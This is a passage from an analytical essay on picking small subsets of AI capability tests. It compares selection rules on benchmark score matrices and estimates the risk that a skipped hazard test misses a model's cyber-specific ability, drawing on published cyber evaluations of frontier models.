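$$F_{\text{FL}}(S) = \sum_j \max_{i \in S} r_{ij}$$

with negative correlations counted as zero. The name comes from the problem of placing a few warehouses so that every customer is close to one. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, applied the rule to benchmarks, and Smola now recommends it.

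Replacing $r_{ij}$ with $r_{ij}^2$ made almost no difference in Smola's data, but it would matter for refusal tests, since some pairs have correlations as low as −0.77. The original rule treats a correlation of −0.77 as no coverage, while the squared version counts it as covering 59% of the variance.

### Greedy selection and its guarantee

Checking every possible set of tests quickly becomes impractical. There are about 4.2 million ways to choose five of 57 tests and 43 billion ways to choose ten. Greedy selection avoids this by adding one test at a time, always the one that raises the rule's value most.

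This works well if the rule is submodular, which means that a test adds less value as the selection grows. For example, once a developer has chosen one of two near-duplicate chemistry tests, the other adds very little. Facility location is submodular, and adding a test never lowers its value.

Together these two properties guarantee that greedy selection comes reasonably close to the best possible set. Suppose the best set has five tests. Adding all five to the current selection would bring its value to at least that of the best set. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding each test separately sum to at least that increase, so one of the five must close at least a fifth of the gap between the current value and the best. The greedy choice closes at least as much. After five steps, at most $0.8^5$, or 33%, of the original gap remains. For larger selections this share rises towards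 $1/e$, or 37%, so greedy selection always achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or 63%, of the best possible value.

Explained variance lacks a guarantee of this kind because a test can become more useful when combined with another. For example, if one test's score is the average of two unrelated tests' scores, the average and one of those scores together determine the other. The guarantee for explained variance instead depends on the data, and for pairs of tests it averaged between 51% and 60% on Smola's four main matrices. Mutual information has no comparable guarantee for ordinary greedy selection, since adding a test can lower the mutual information.

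In practice, greedy selection does much better than these guarantees. Smola compared it with the best possible set of three tests on the same four matrices. On average, greedy selection reached at least 98.8% of the best value for facility location and 97.7% for explained variance.

The guarantee applies only to the value the rule assigns, which the developer calculates from estimated correlations. A selection can come within 1% of the best value and still omit the only test that would have detected a hazard.

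### A suite with one outlier

Smola illustrates the four rules with a suite of seven tests. Three are near-duplicate chemistry tests. Two others correlate weakly with chemistry, and a sixth is a slightly noisy average of those two. The seventh correlates with none of the others.

Smola gives no numbers for this suite, so this example uses made-up ones to show how the rules work. Suppose the chemistry tests have correlations of 0.95 with each other, and the other two tests are history and law. History and law have a correlation of 0.1 with each chemistry test, 0 with each other and 0.7 with their average, so the average has a correlation of 0.14 with each chemistry test. The table shows what each test would add under facility location with squared correlations, and under entropy once the selection includes one chemistry test.

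| Candidate | Coverage gain, first step | Coverage gain, second step | Unexplained share, second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chemistry test | 2.84 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average of history and law | 2.04 | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| History or law | 1.52 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| Outlier | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both coverage rules first pick a chemistry test, which can stand in for the other two chemistry tests, and then add the average, which partly stands in for history and law. All the tests tie on entropy at the first step, so Smola chooses by explained variance, which again gives a chemistry test. At the second step, the entropy rule adds the outlier because it has the largest unexplained share of variance.

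The mutual information criterion selects the average first because the other tests predict it best. In Smola's account, the third selection is a second chemistry test, which adds almost nothing to the first chemistry test but is easy to predict from the third one.

By the $R^2$ formula, the two tests that the coverage rules choose explain 56% of the variance in the other five, compared with 37% for the two that entropy chooses. If the outlier is a test of exploit building and the budget covers only two tests, the coverage rules predict scores best but omit the test for that hazard.

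With a budget of three, the coverage rules would include the outlier. Its gain is 1 whatever else the developer has chosen, while the other tests' gains shrink as the selection covers them. Whether the rules select the outlier depends on how many groups of related tests compete with it, not on how dangerous the capability it measures is. If the suite had five trios like the chemistry tests and the budget were five, all five choices would come from the trios.

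Selecting tests by entropy is not a reliable way to find hazards either. A test whose scores are mostly luck also correlates with nothing else, so selecting by entropy would favor it just as much.

### Weighting by severity and requiring tests

A developer could make a coverage rule take danger into account by giving each test a weight $w_j$ for the severity of the harm it concerns:

$$F_w(S) = \sum_j w_j \max_{i \in S} r_{ij}^2$$

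This weighted rule is an illustration, not a method from Smola or Yao and colleagues. In the suite above, giving the outlier a weight of 10 and every other test a weight of 1 raises the outlier's first-step gain to 10. The best chemistry test's gain stays at 2.84, so the rule picks the outlier first, as it would with any weight above 2.84. The weighted rule keeps the 63% guarantee because multiplying a test's credit by a positive constant preserves diminishing returns.

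Choosing the weights requires judging how bad it would be to miss each hazard, and the correlations don't help with that judgment. Weighting also can't protect against a hazard that no test in the suite measures.

Even a large weight doesn't guarantee that the developer runs the hazard test itself. Suppose a cheap coding benchmark has a correlation of 0.9 with the exploit test, which costs ten times as much. With a weight of 10 on the exploit score, choosing the exploit test gains 10.8 and choosing the coding benchmark gains 9.1. Ranking by gain per dollar therefore puts the coding benchmark first. Predicting the exploit score from that benchmark alone leaves a typical error of 0.44 standard deviations, which may be too large for a model near the threshold.

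When a verdict depends on a test's actual result, the simplest solution is to make that test mandatory. The developer starts $S$ with the mandatory tests and lets greedy selection fill the remaining places. Smola points out that facility location still has diminishing returns in this case. The 63% guarantee then applies to what the additional tests contribute.

### Results on general benchmarks

Smola compared the rules on eleven score matrices built from public results, none of which consists of dangerous capability evaluations. Smola repeatedly set aside a tenth of the models, used the others to estimate the correlations and choose the tests, and then predicted how the models set aside scored on the tests not chosen. The predictions are measured by $R^2$, where 1 means perfect and 0 means no better than guessing each test's average.

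The table gives the average $R^2$ with five chosen tests on the four main matrices. MMLU is a knowledge test with 57 subjects, and MTEB tests models that turn text into numerical representations. MERGED combines nine leaderboards, and BenchPress collects scores from papers and developers' documents.

| Matrix | Models × tests | Filled | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Random |
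|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5,452 × 57 | 100% | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| MTEB | 263 × 56 | 77% | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| MERGED | 118 × 114 | 31% | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| BenchPress | 83 × 49 | 34% | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.059 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

Across all eleven matrices, with three, five or ten tests, facility location was significantly better than random selection in 16 of 32 comparisons and never significantly worse. It also beat each information rule in 15 comparisons and never lost significantly. Explained variance beat it in six, by at most 0.005. Smola has withdrawn an earlier version's recommendation of mutual information, which rested on a tie broken by rounding errors.

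A prediction with an $R^2$ of 0.92 has a typical error of 0.28 standard deviations, and one with an $R^2$ of 0.61 has a typical error of 0.62. Much of the accuracy on MMLU comes from how similar its subjects are, since even five random subjects give an $R^2$ of 0.89. Choosing carefully matters more with a single subject, where facility location reaches 0.86, compared with 0.75 for random selection.

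A coverage rule can include unusual tests once it has covered the large groups, as facility location did on MMLU. It picked professional psychology, which was the best substitute for 27 other subjects, a miscellaneous category, which was the best for 21, and elementary mathematics, which was the best for four. Its last two picks, college mathematics and abstract algebra, were not the best substitute for any other subject, but they were the subjects that the earlier picks covered worst.

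On BenchPress, no rule was significantly better than random selection. For the explained-variance rule, the estimated correlations implied an $R^2$ of 0.76, but the actual $R^2$ was −0.09. On MMLU, the implied and actual values were 0.921 and 0.920. A developer with a sparse matrix therefore cannot trust the accuracy implied by its own correlations, and has to check the predictions on models not used to choose the tests.

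The number of past models matters as much as the choice of rule. When Smola used only a tenth of the MERGED models, about twelve, facility location fell from 0.614 to 0.137, while random selection reached 0.142. Studies of hazard tests often have no more models than that, so their correlations may not help decide which tests to drop.

Evaluators can instead choose tests by their content, which requires no past results. Yao and colleagues did this by applying facility location to individual prompts. They measured how similar the prompts and their answers were in meaning, then selected between 70 and 200 of about 61,000 prompts from 35 general benchmarks. For 18 frontier models, these selections reproduced the full scores better than twelve other methods did. But two biology tasks can be about the same virus while one requires recall and the other requires hours of laboratory planning, so similar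 text is weak evidence that one hazard test can replace another.

Yao and colleagues also warn that an average can hide large errors. If a selection overestimates a model's coding ability and underestimates its mathematical ability, the errors cancel and the overall score looks accurate. They therefore also measured the error in each area. A developer could do the same for biology, cyber and autonomy.

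### New models, real costs and missing domains

A developer wants to use the selected tests on models that do not exist yet. Smola tried this on several leaderboards, using older models to choose five tests and then predicting the scores of later models. On HELM Lite, a small general suite, with 30 older models and 61 later ones, the predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.72 when the tests were chosen by facility location and 0.38 when they were chosen at random.

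Part of that success came from predicting that newer models would score differently as a group. When Smola measured errors against the new models' average, the figure for facility location fell from 0.72 to 0.37. On Epoch AI data with a cutoff of January 2025, that figure was −0.96, and no rule did better than guessing the new models' average. Predictions can therefore track general progress but still give little information about which new models are unusually good at something.

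Unfamiliar model families cause a similar problem. When Smola held out one family of MTEB models at a time, the average $R^2$ for facility location was 0.62, compared with 0.77 when the held-out models were chosen at random. The $R^2$ for individual families ranged from 0.32 for one developer's models to 0.87 for another's.

Because tests differ in price and length, a budget in dollars or questions is more realistic than a fixed number of tests. Smola's version of greedy selection repeatedly adds whichever test still fits the budget and has the largest gain per dollar or question. It then compares the resulting set with the best single test that fits the budget and keeps the better of the two. For facility location, this guarantees at least half of 63%, or about 32%, of the best possible value.

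Adjusting for subject size helped greatly on MMLU, whose subjects have between 100 and 1,534 questions. With 1% of the questions, the rule that adjusted for size reached an $R^2$ of 0.84, compared with 0.71 for random selection and 0.37 for the rule that ignored size. Taking the smallest subjects first did about as well as the adjusted rule. On MTEB, the adjustment made no significant difference.

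How cost is measured also matters, since on HELM Lite the number of questions in a test had a correlation of only 0.14 with the number of tokens it used. Smola did not model the cost of human evaluations, where a cost-aware rule would disfavor tests that are both expensive and unlike the others. If an uplift trial is unrelated to the rest of the suite and costs a hundred times as much as a question set, its gain per dollar at the first step is at most a hundredth of the question set's. The gap narrows as the selection covers the other tests, but by then the remaining budget may be too small for the trial.

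Smola also examined how well the chosen tests predict a whole group of tests that was excluded from the selection process. A developer is in roughly this situation when they choose biology and autonomy tests and hope these will also reveal something about cyber capabilities. On MTEB and MERGED, the chosen tests predicted the excluded group no better than random tests did. They did slightly better than random tests on MMLU and one related matrix, where a strong general factor links all the groups.

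Part of the solution is to count the missing group's tests in the rule even if the developer doesn't plan to run them. This raised the $R^2$ for the missing group from 0.67 to 0.71 on MTEB, and from 0.56 to 0.61 on version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard. This approach requires scores on those tests from some past models, so a developer who wants to skip cyber tests later has to run them for a while first.

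In another experiment, Smola imitated leaked test questions by raising the scores of a random 30% of models on one benchmark by a fifth of the scale. On MMLU, the altered subject fell from third place to about fourteenth under facility location and rose from 57th to about tenth under entropy. Smola considers it a strength that coverage rules rank the altered benchmark lower, because contaminated tests are unreliable. However, a real skill present in 30% of models and unrelated to their other abilities would change the correlations in the same way.

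### Predicting a scorecard from five tests

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, are more optimistic about predicting benchmark scores. They collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering coding, mathematics, tool use, vision and other general abilities. A few of the benchmarks concern hazards, such as the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGym. The data contain 2,604 scores, only 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

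Their method, also called BenchPress, first stretches the percentage scale near 0 and 100, where small differences can mean a lot. It then predicts each score from four parts: an overall level, an adjustment for the model, an adjustment for the benchmark, and a two-factor term for how well the model and benchmark match. Two factors predicted hidden scores better than one or three did, which fits the earlier evidence that benchmark scores have few dimensions. With half of each model's scores hidden, the median error was 4.6 points, while guessing each benchmark's average gave an error of about 10 points.

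To find the most useful tests to run, Zeng and Papailiopoulos then added benchmarks one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduced the median prediction error. The first five were GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions), Codeforces (a programming rating), MMLU-Pro (a knowledge test) and ARC-AGI-1 (a puzzle test). These predicted the rest of the models' public scores with a median error of 3.93 points, compared with 4.55 for a set of five cheaper benchmarks.

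The median error of 3.93 makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is, for two reasons. First, Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five tests using the same scores on which they measured the error. Second, they counted the scores on those five tests as predictions with zero error. As many as 420 of the 2,604 scores could be from those tests, in which case the reported median would be only the 40th percentile of the errors on scores the method had to predict.

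A more realistic test used 27 newly released models and, for each one, trained the method only on earlier models. With five randomly chosen scores known for the new model, the median error was 4.83 points, compared with 9.20 with one known score and 2.57 with ten. But the known scores again count as zero error, which matters a lot for models with few results. Grok 3 Beta, for example, had only 21 scores, so with ten known, its median error of 0.5 is the smallest of the eleven real errors.

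Zeng and Papailiopoulos also studied when the predictions fail. Errors were larger for benchmarks with widely varying scores, few tested models, or no close correlation with another benchmark. They were also larger for weaker models, models without built-in reasoning, models with few known scores, and models unlike any other in the matrix. Recent models' scores were harder to predict from those of older models alone. Removing every other benchmark in the same category made no significant difference, so predicting a coding score, for instance, did not require other coding scores.

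Most benchmarks appeared to have a close neighbour, with a median correlation of 0.97 between a benchmark and its best match. The lowest was 0.62, for a benchmark labelled "Safety", so the test whose name was closest to the subject of hazards was the hardest to replace. However, many of the high correlations are doubtful because some pairs of benchmarks share only five models. With five models, two unrelated tests have a correlation stronger than 0.85 about 7% of the time, so a search through dozens of candidates will usually find such a correlation by chance.

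Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a second predictor that estimates each prediction's likely error from how much different methods disagree and how much data supports the score. The median actual error was only 1.83 points for the fifth of predictions with the lowest estimated error. A developer could use such a predictor to decide which tests to run. But it uses only a model's other scores, so it might underestimate the error for a model with an otherwise ordinary profile and one unusual ability.

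The errors also vary widely, which the median doesn't show. On average, the intervals meant to contain 90% of the true scores were about 27 points wide. If the threshold on an exploit-building test is 50 and the predicted score is 40, an interval of that width centered on the prediction runs from 26.5 to 53.5. This range includes the threshold, so the developer would still have to run the test.

### Why the two verdicts differ

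Smola found that no rule beat random selection on BenchPress, but Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that five well-chosen benchmarks clearly beat random ones on a later, larger version of the same collection. The selection rules don't explain the different results, since Smola shows that with a linear predictor, Zeng and Papailiopoulos's rule becomes greedy explained variance, one of the two coverage rules.

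The two studies measure error so differently that the same predictions could look good in one and useless in the other. Suppose nine predictions are off by 4 points and a tenth is off by 40. The median error is 4 points. The mean squared error is 174, and if scores on the tests have a standard deviation of 13 points, $R^2$ is −0.03. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the median because a few large misses would otherwise dominate the result.

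Smola's prediction model also needs more data than Zeng and Papailiopoulos's. It requires a correlation for every pair of tests, or 1,176 for the 49 tests, estimated from roughly 1,400 scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's needs only an adjustment and two factor values for each model and each test, or 396 numbers for a matrix of that size. When Smola tried a similar method on BenchPress, the $R^2$ for facility location rose from 0.05 to 0.18, but the increase was not statistically significant, and random selection did about as well.

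Missing scores also affect the two studies differently. Smola predicted each model's results from whichever of the five chosen benchmarks already had scores for it, which would be fewer than two per model if those five were reported no more often than the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave the method five actual scores for every new release. Missing scores explain only part of Smola's result. The actual $R^2$ for explained variance was 0.84 below the predicted one, and Smola attributes 0.19 of that gap to missing scores and most of the rest to poorly estimated correlations.

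A median error of 4 or 5 points may be good enough for filling in a general scorecard. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's predictions put two models in the right order on a benchmark 92% of the time when the true gap between them was at least five points. Large errors matter more when deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, because the prediction that misses by 40 points may be the one for a model with an unusual ability. Squared error gives such misses more weight, so Smola's results are the better guide for that decision, though neither study measured how often predicted scores fall on the wrong side of a threshold.

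## Abilities specific to one task, and why a factor model treats them as noise

A developer who predicts a model's test score instead of running the test can be wrong for two reasons. Every score depends partly on luck, which varies between runs. The model may also be consistently better or worse at that task than its other scores suggest. These consistent differences are the ones that can hide a hazard, but a score matrix with one run per model doesn't separate them from luck. Most of the evidence in this section comes from real agentic cyber evaluations of frontier models, especially Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

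### Shared variance, specific variance and error

The one-factor model divides a score into a part that comes from general ability and a remainder. The remainder has two parts of its own:

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + s_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is how much better or worse model $i$ really is at test $j$ than its general ability implies, and $e_{ij}$ is measurement error. If the three parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the score, which is 1 after rescaling:

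$$1 = \underbrace{\lambda_j^2}_{\text{shared}} + \underbrace{\sigma_{s}^2}_{\text{specific}} + \underbrace{\sigma_{e}^2}_{\text{error}}$$

The correlations between tests determine only the variance that the tests share. The rest of test $j$'s variance, $1 - \lambda_j^2$, consists of specific variance and error. With only one run per model, any split between the two fits the data equally well.

Running the test twice on each model separates them. The shared and specific parts are the same in both runs, while the error is different. The correlation between the two runs, known as the test's reliability $\rho_j$, therefore equals the shared variance plus the specific variance, so

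$$\sigma_s^2 = \rho_j - \lambda_j^2$$

Suppose an exploit-building test has a reliability of 0.90 and a loading of 0.8 on the general factor, so the factor explains 0.64 of the test's variance. Of the remaining 0.36, 0.10 is error variance and 0.26 is specific variance. Almost three quarters of the variance that the general factor does not explain therefore reflects real differences between models.

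A factor model does not use this distinction when it estimates general ability. It weights each test in proportion to $\lambda_j/(1-\lambda_j^2)$, which depends on the size of the remainder but not on its makeup. Suppose two tests both have loadings of 0.5. One has a reliability of 0.95, so 70% of its variance is a stable ability that no other test in the suite measures. The other has a reliability of 0.25, so 75% of its variance is luck. Both get the same low weight. For the same reason, a coverage rule with a tight budget can omit either test.

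Estimating reliability takes a fair number of models. With two runs on each of twelve models and an observed correlation of 0.90, the 95% interval for the reliability is 0.67 to 0.97. Even if the shared variance were known to be 0.64, the specific variance could be from 0.03 to 0.33. Agentic tests offer a better way to estimate the error, because testers often make several attempts per model anyway, and the scatter among one model's attempts measures the error directly.

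Repeating the same tasks with the same prompts averages out luck in the model's answers, but it doesn't remove the effect of an awkward answer format or a badly fitting tool, which would hurt the same models each time. The calculation would count that effect as specific variance, although it has nothing to do with ability. Using new tasks of the same type, or a new format, is a stricter check. For example, Anthropic's exploit test on the Firefox browser consists of 250 trials that start from 50 categories of crash, but nearly every run in which Mythos Preview succeeded relied on the same two bugs. The trials precisely measured how well the model exploits those two bugs. To learn whether the skill went further, Anthropic removed the two bugs and ran the test again. Mythos Preview still outperformed earlier models, and across the two versions of the test it used four distinct bugs, compared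 with one for Claude Opus 4.6.

An average can hide a specific strength that repeated measurement confirms, as an example from another part of machine learning shows. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 prediction methods on 51 datasets of tabular data, with nine or ten repetitions per dataset. A method counted as irreplaceable on a dataset if it had the lowest error and every other method was significantly worse. Nine of the 27 were irreplaceable on at least one dataset, including some with mediocre overall rankings. A hypothetical method that came sixth on every dataset would have the best average rank without ever being the best choice. The repetitions reuse the same data, so the tests probably find too many significant differences, and the methods are not language models.

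### The chance that a skipped test hides a hazard

The specific variance gives the risk of relying on a prediction. In the exploit example, its square root is 0.51, so that is the typical gap between a model's true ability at exploits and the ability its general level predicts. Suppose the prediction puts a new model one standard deviation below the danger threshold. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the chance that the model is truly above the threshold is

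$$\Pr(s > 1) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{1}{0.51}\right) \approx 2.5\%$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A developer who cleared forty models like this one would expect to have cleared one dangerous model.

The developer needed repeated runs to calculate this figure. The chance would be zero if the whole remainder of 0.36 were error, and 4.8% if it were all specific to the task. A matrix with one run per model is consistent with either case.

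The calculation also assumes that the developer knows the model's general ability exactly, but a small suite only estimates it. If that estimate has a standard error of 0.3 on the general factor, the typical gap grows from 0.51 to 0.56, and the chance rises to 3.8%.

The normal distribution is the most doubtful assumption. It suits gaps that come from many small, independent influences. Training aimed at one task is a single large influence that affects only a few models, which makes the upper tail heavier. Suppose one in twenty new models has had such training, which raises its ability at the task by 1.5 standard deviations. The heavier tail may not show up in past data, because at that rate a dozen past models would include no specially trained model 54% of the time.

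| Predicted position | Chance of being above the threshold, normal gaps | Chance if one model in twenty has had special training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| 1.5 below | 0.16% | 2.7% |
| 2 below | 0.004% | 0.8% |

The normal assumption understates the risk most for the model that looks safest. For a model two standard deviations below the threshold, the true chance is almost 200 times the calculated one.

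Heavy tails do less harm close to the threshold if they are symmetric and the total variance stays at 0.26. Under a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common choice for heavy tails, the 2.5% falls slightly to 2.1%, while the 0.004% still rises to 0.3%. The effects of special training are not symmetric, though, because companies train models to get better at things, and few would spend money to make a model unusually bad at building exploits while leaving its other abilities unchanged.

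### The argument for a small suite

The case for running only a few tests can be written as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Models' past scores on different tests share most of their variance.
2. A few tests therefore predict the others closely.
3. In a new model, an untested hazard will follow the tested abilities as it did in past models.
4. So a few tests are enough.

The evidence for shared variance is strong for general benchmarks, fairly strong for multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge, and weaker for refusal tests. There is very little published evidence either way for long agentic evaluations of hazards.

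How closely a few tests predict the others depends on the data. Five tests predicted the other MMLU subjects very well in Smola's experiments but were nearly useless on a sparse collection of frontier models' scores. High shared variance does not guarantee close prediction either. The exploit test above has a shared variance of 0.64, but predictions of its scores still have a typical error of 0.6 standard deviations.

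Past data can't establish that an untested hazard will follow the tested abilities, because that depends on how the developer trains the next model. Every prediction from general ability assumes that the specific part $s$ averages zero. The fitting procedure makes this true across past models. But if a developer trains a new model heavily on exploit building, the expected value of $s$ for that model is well above zero, and its scores on biology or mathematics won't reveal this. The conclusion that the hazard will follow the tested abilities can therefore be false even if the premises about shared variance and close prediction are true.

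A model could plausibly develop an ability specific to building exploits. A program can check whether an exploit works, so a developer can automatically reward a model for each success over many thousands of attempts. Judging a plan for a laboratory experiment is much slower.

In defence of the premise, skills often spread between tasks, so part of the effect of such training might show up in the general test scores. The developer also knows what it trained the model on, and could make predictions only for other hazards. The risk remains, though, because ordinary training on software can make a model better at building exploits without anyone intending it. The direct way to check the premise for a new model is to run the hazard test, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

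The conclusion needs one more assumption, that the prediction errors are small compared with the model's distance from the threshold.

### What cyber tests showed about Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Because of a large gain in hacking ability, it restricted the model to selected organisations, which would use it to secure their software. Many of the available tests were too easy, so whether a small suite would have caught that gain depends on which tests it contained.

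On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag hacking puzzles, Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges Anthropic ran, in every one of ten trials. On CyberGym, where models must reproduce known flaws in real software, it scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for Opus 4.6. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that when the company released the model, no public exploit benchmark was difficult enough to capture its abilities. Anthropic had instead measured those abilities by having the model search for unknown flaws and build exploits for them. Even a developer who ran every public exploit benchmark in April would therefore not have measured how large the gain was.

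The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a clear improvement with its own, harder tests. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model must attack in many steps. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did not finish "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates industrial equipment. Neither range has active defenders, so the results don't show that the model could break into a well-protected network.

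AISI later received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten.

Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, which is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was the stronger model. If the two were equally capable and finished nine of the twenty attempts in total, Mythos Preview would still lead by at least three about 18% of the time by chance. AISI's shorter tasks didn't distinguish the models either. On the six that would take an expert more than eight hours, Mythos Preview succeeded every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit.

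Some observers therefore concluded that Mythos Preview was nothing special. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traces that view to two causes. Some testers had used the early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others had used the stronger version that Anthropic released in April, but on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum.

Saturation can hide a difference in ability between two models. Suppose a model's expected score follows the S-shaped curve that item response theory uses for single items, with a discrimination of 1. Two models whose abilities lie 3 and 4 units above an easy test's difficulty would score 95% and 98%, a gap of about one challenge on Cybench's full set of 40. On a test 4 units harder, the same two models would score 27% and 50%.

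Saturation can also mislead a developer who chooses tests by correlation. Once every strong model scores close to 100% on a cyber test, the test's results are very easy to predict. The test looks redundant because it no longer measures differences between those models, and the developer might drop it, believing that the other tests already cover cyber.

Two harder benchmarks appeared within weeks of the April announcement. One of them, ExploitBench, divides the work of attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine into 16 capabilities, the highest of which is running any code the attacker likes. Mythos Preview reached that level on 21 of 41 flaws, while no other model reached it on any flaw with the standard tools, a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain. One of the other models reached it on two flaws with a proprietary scaffold, so elicitation affects this comparison too.

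ExploitGym covers 898 flaws in a wider range of software. Given two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview built a working exploit from the intended flaw 157 times, and Opus 4.6 did so 15 times. Epoch AI estimates that only about 65% of the flaws allow an attacker to take control, which raises the scores to 27% for Mythos Preview and 3% for Opus 4.6. Both are well below 100%, so the test can still show differences between stronger models. In a third test, based on twelve recent attacks on smart contracts (programs that manage cryptocurrency), Cheng and colleagues found that only Mythos Preview succeeded in every case. In simulation it took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model.

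### How far ahead of the trend it was

To put these results on one scale, Epoch AI built a cyber version of its general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *Domain-specific ECI* explains the method, which applies the two-parameter curve to whole benchmarks instead of single items. Each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope, and a model's expected score depends on how far its capability is above or below the difficulty. Epoch first fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes on general and cyber benchmarks together. It then holds the difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from its cyber scores alone. The results are on the same scale as the general index, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

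A model with a higher cyber score than general score does better on cyber tests than its general level suggests. The difference between the two scores therefore estimates its cyber-specific ability across the whole domain rather than on one test. The index can show when one model jumps ahead in cyber, but not whether cyber abilities have grown faster than others over the years, because the method forces both scores to rise at the same overall pace.

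Epoch used about fifteen cyber benchmarks to estimate in June that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and the smart-contract tests. The two intervals overlap, but results on the separate exploit benchmarks leave little doubt that the April version of Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits.

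Most of the benchmarks measure how well models build exploits, and Epoch found the evidence on finding flaws much less clear. In April, 21 large organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 level, and in May they disclosed 262% more. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, and with the same funding, older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited software library, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

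The security company XBOW saw a larger gain, with Mythos Preview missing 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. XBOW rated the model excellent at some kinds of detection, but only fair at modelling threats and mediocre at judging whether commands were safe. An average cyber score can therefore hide specific strengths and weaknesses, just as an average over a whole suite can.

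### Whether the jump was specific to cyber

Whether Mythos Preview had an ability specific to cyber depends roughly on its lead in cyber minus its lead in general ability, so being 7 months ahead of the cyber trend isn't enough to show that it did. If the model was also 7 months ahead in everything else, its general scores would have predicted its cyber scores, and the premise that hazards follow tested abilities would have held.

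Two opposing explanations for the gains appeared within days of the announcement. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* attributed the dangers to general improvements rather than any specialised cyber training. Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suspected without inside knowledge of the training that Mythos was probably the first model to receive serious reinforcement learning on cyber tasks.

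There is good evidence of a general jump. Anthropic maintains its own version of Epoch's index, based on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It calculated that its models' rate of improvement rose by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview, depending on where the earlier period ends. A later Anthropic estimate, quoted by a reader in the discussion of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, puts Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, a lead of about five months. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only one point above the same trend.

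Scores on individual benchmarks outside cyber rose too. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* lists a rise from 75% to 89% on a test of reading scientific figures, where human experts score 77%, and from 83% to 93% on a test of locating things on a screen. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz attributes Mythos Preview's lead over the trend to its larger size, which would be expected to help with many tasks.

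A general gain can also produce a sudden jump in hacking without any cyber training, because a full attack succeeds only if every step does. If an attack has 20 steps and the model's reliability on each rises from 90% to 97%, its chance of completing the attack rises from 12% to 54%. AISI's results look somewhat like this. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the average number of completed steps rose from 16 to 22, while the number of complete attacks rose from none to three. This could also explain why building exploits, which requires a long chain of steps, improved more clearly than finding flaws. But training on exploits would produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't help decide between the two explanations.

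Anthropic's index may misstate the size of the general jump. Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could emphasise or hide the model's strengths. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, so saturation may have hidden some of the general jump, as it had hidden part of the cyber jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the concern that Anthropic may optimise more for its internal benchmarks than for public ones, which would inflate the scores.

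Epoch's public index would be a useful check, but it has no general score for Mythos Preview. The closest substitute is Claude Fable 5, from June. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model, with extra safeguards in Fable 5 that should make little difference on general benchmarks. Fable 5 scores 162.5 on Epoch's index. The general trend, which rises by 14 points a year, stood at 159.5 on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview was no better in general than Fable 5, its successor, it was at most about 2.5 months ahead of the trend. The uncertainty in Fable 5's score alone allows for anything from no lead to about five months.

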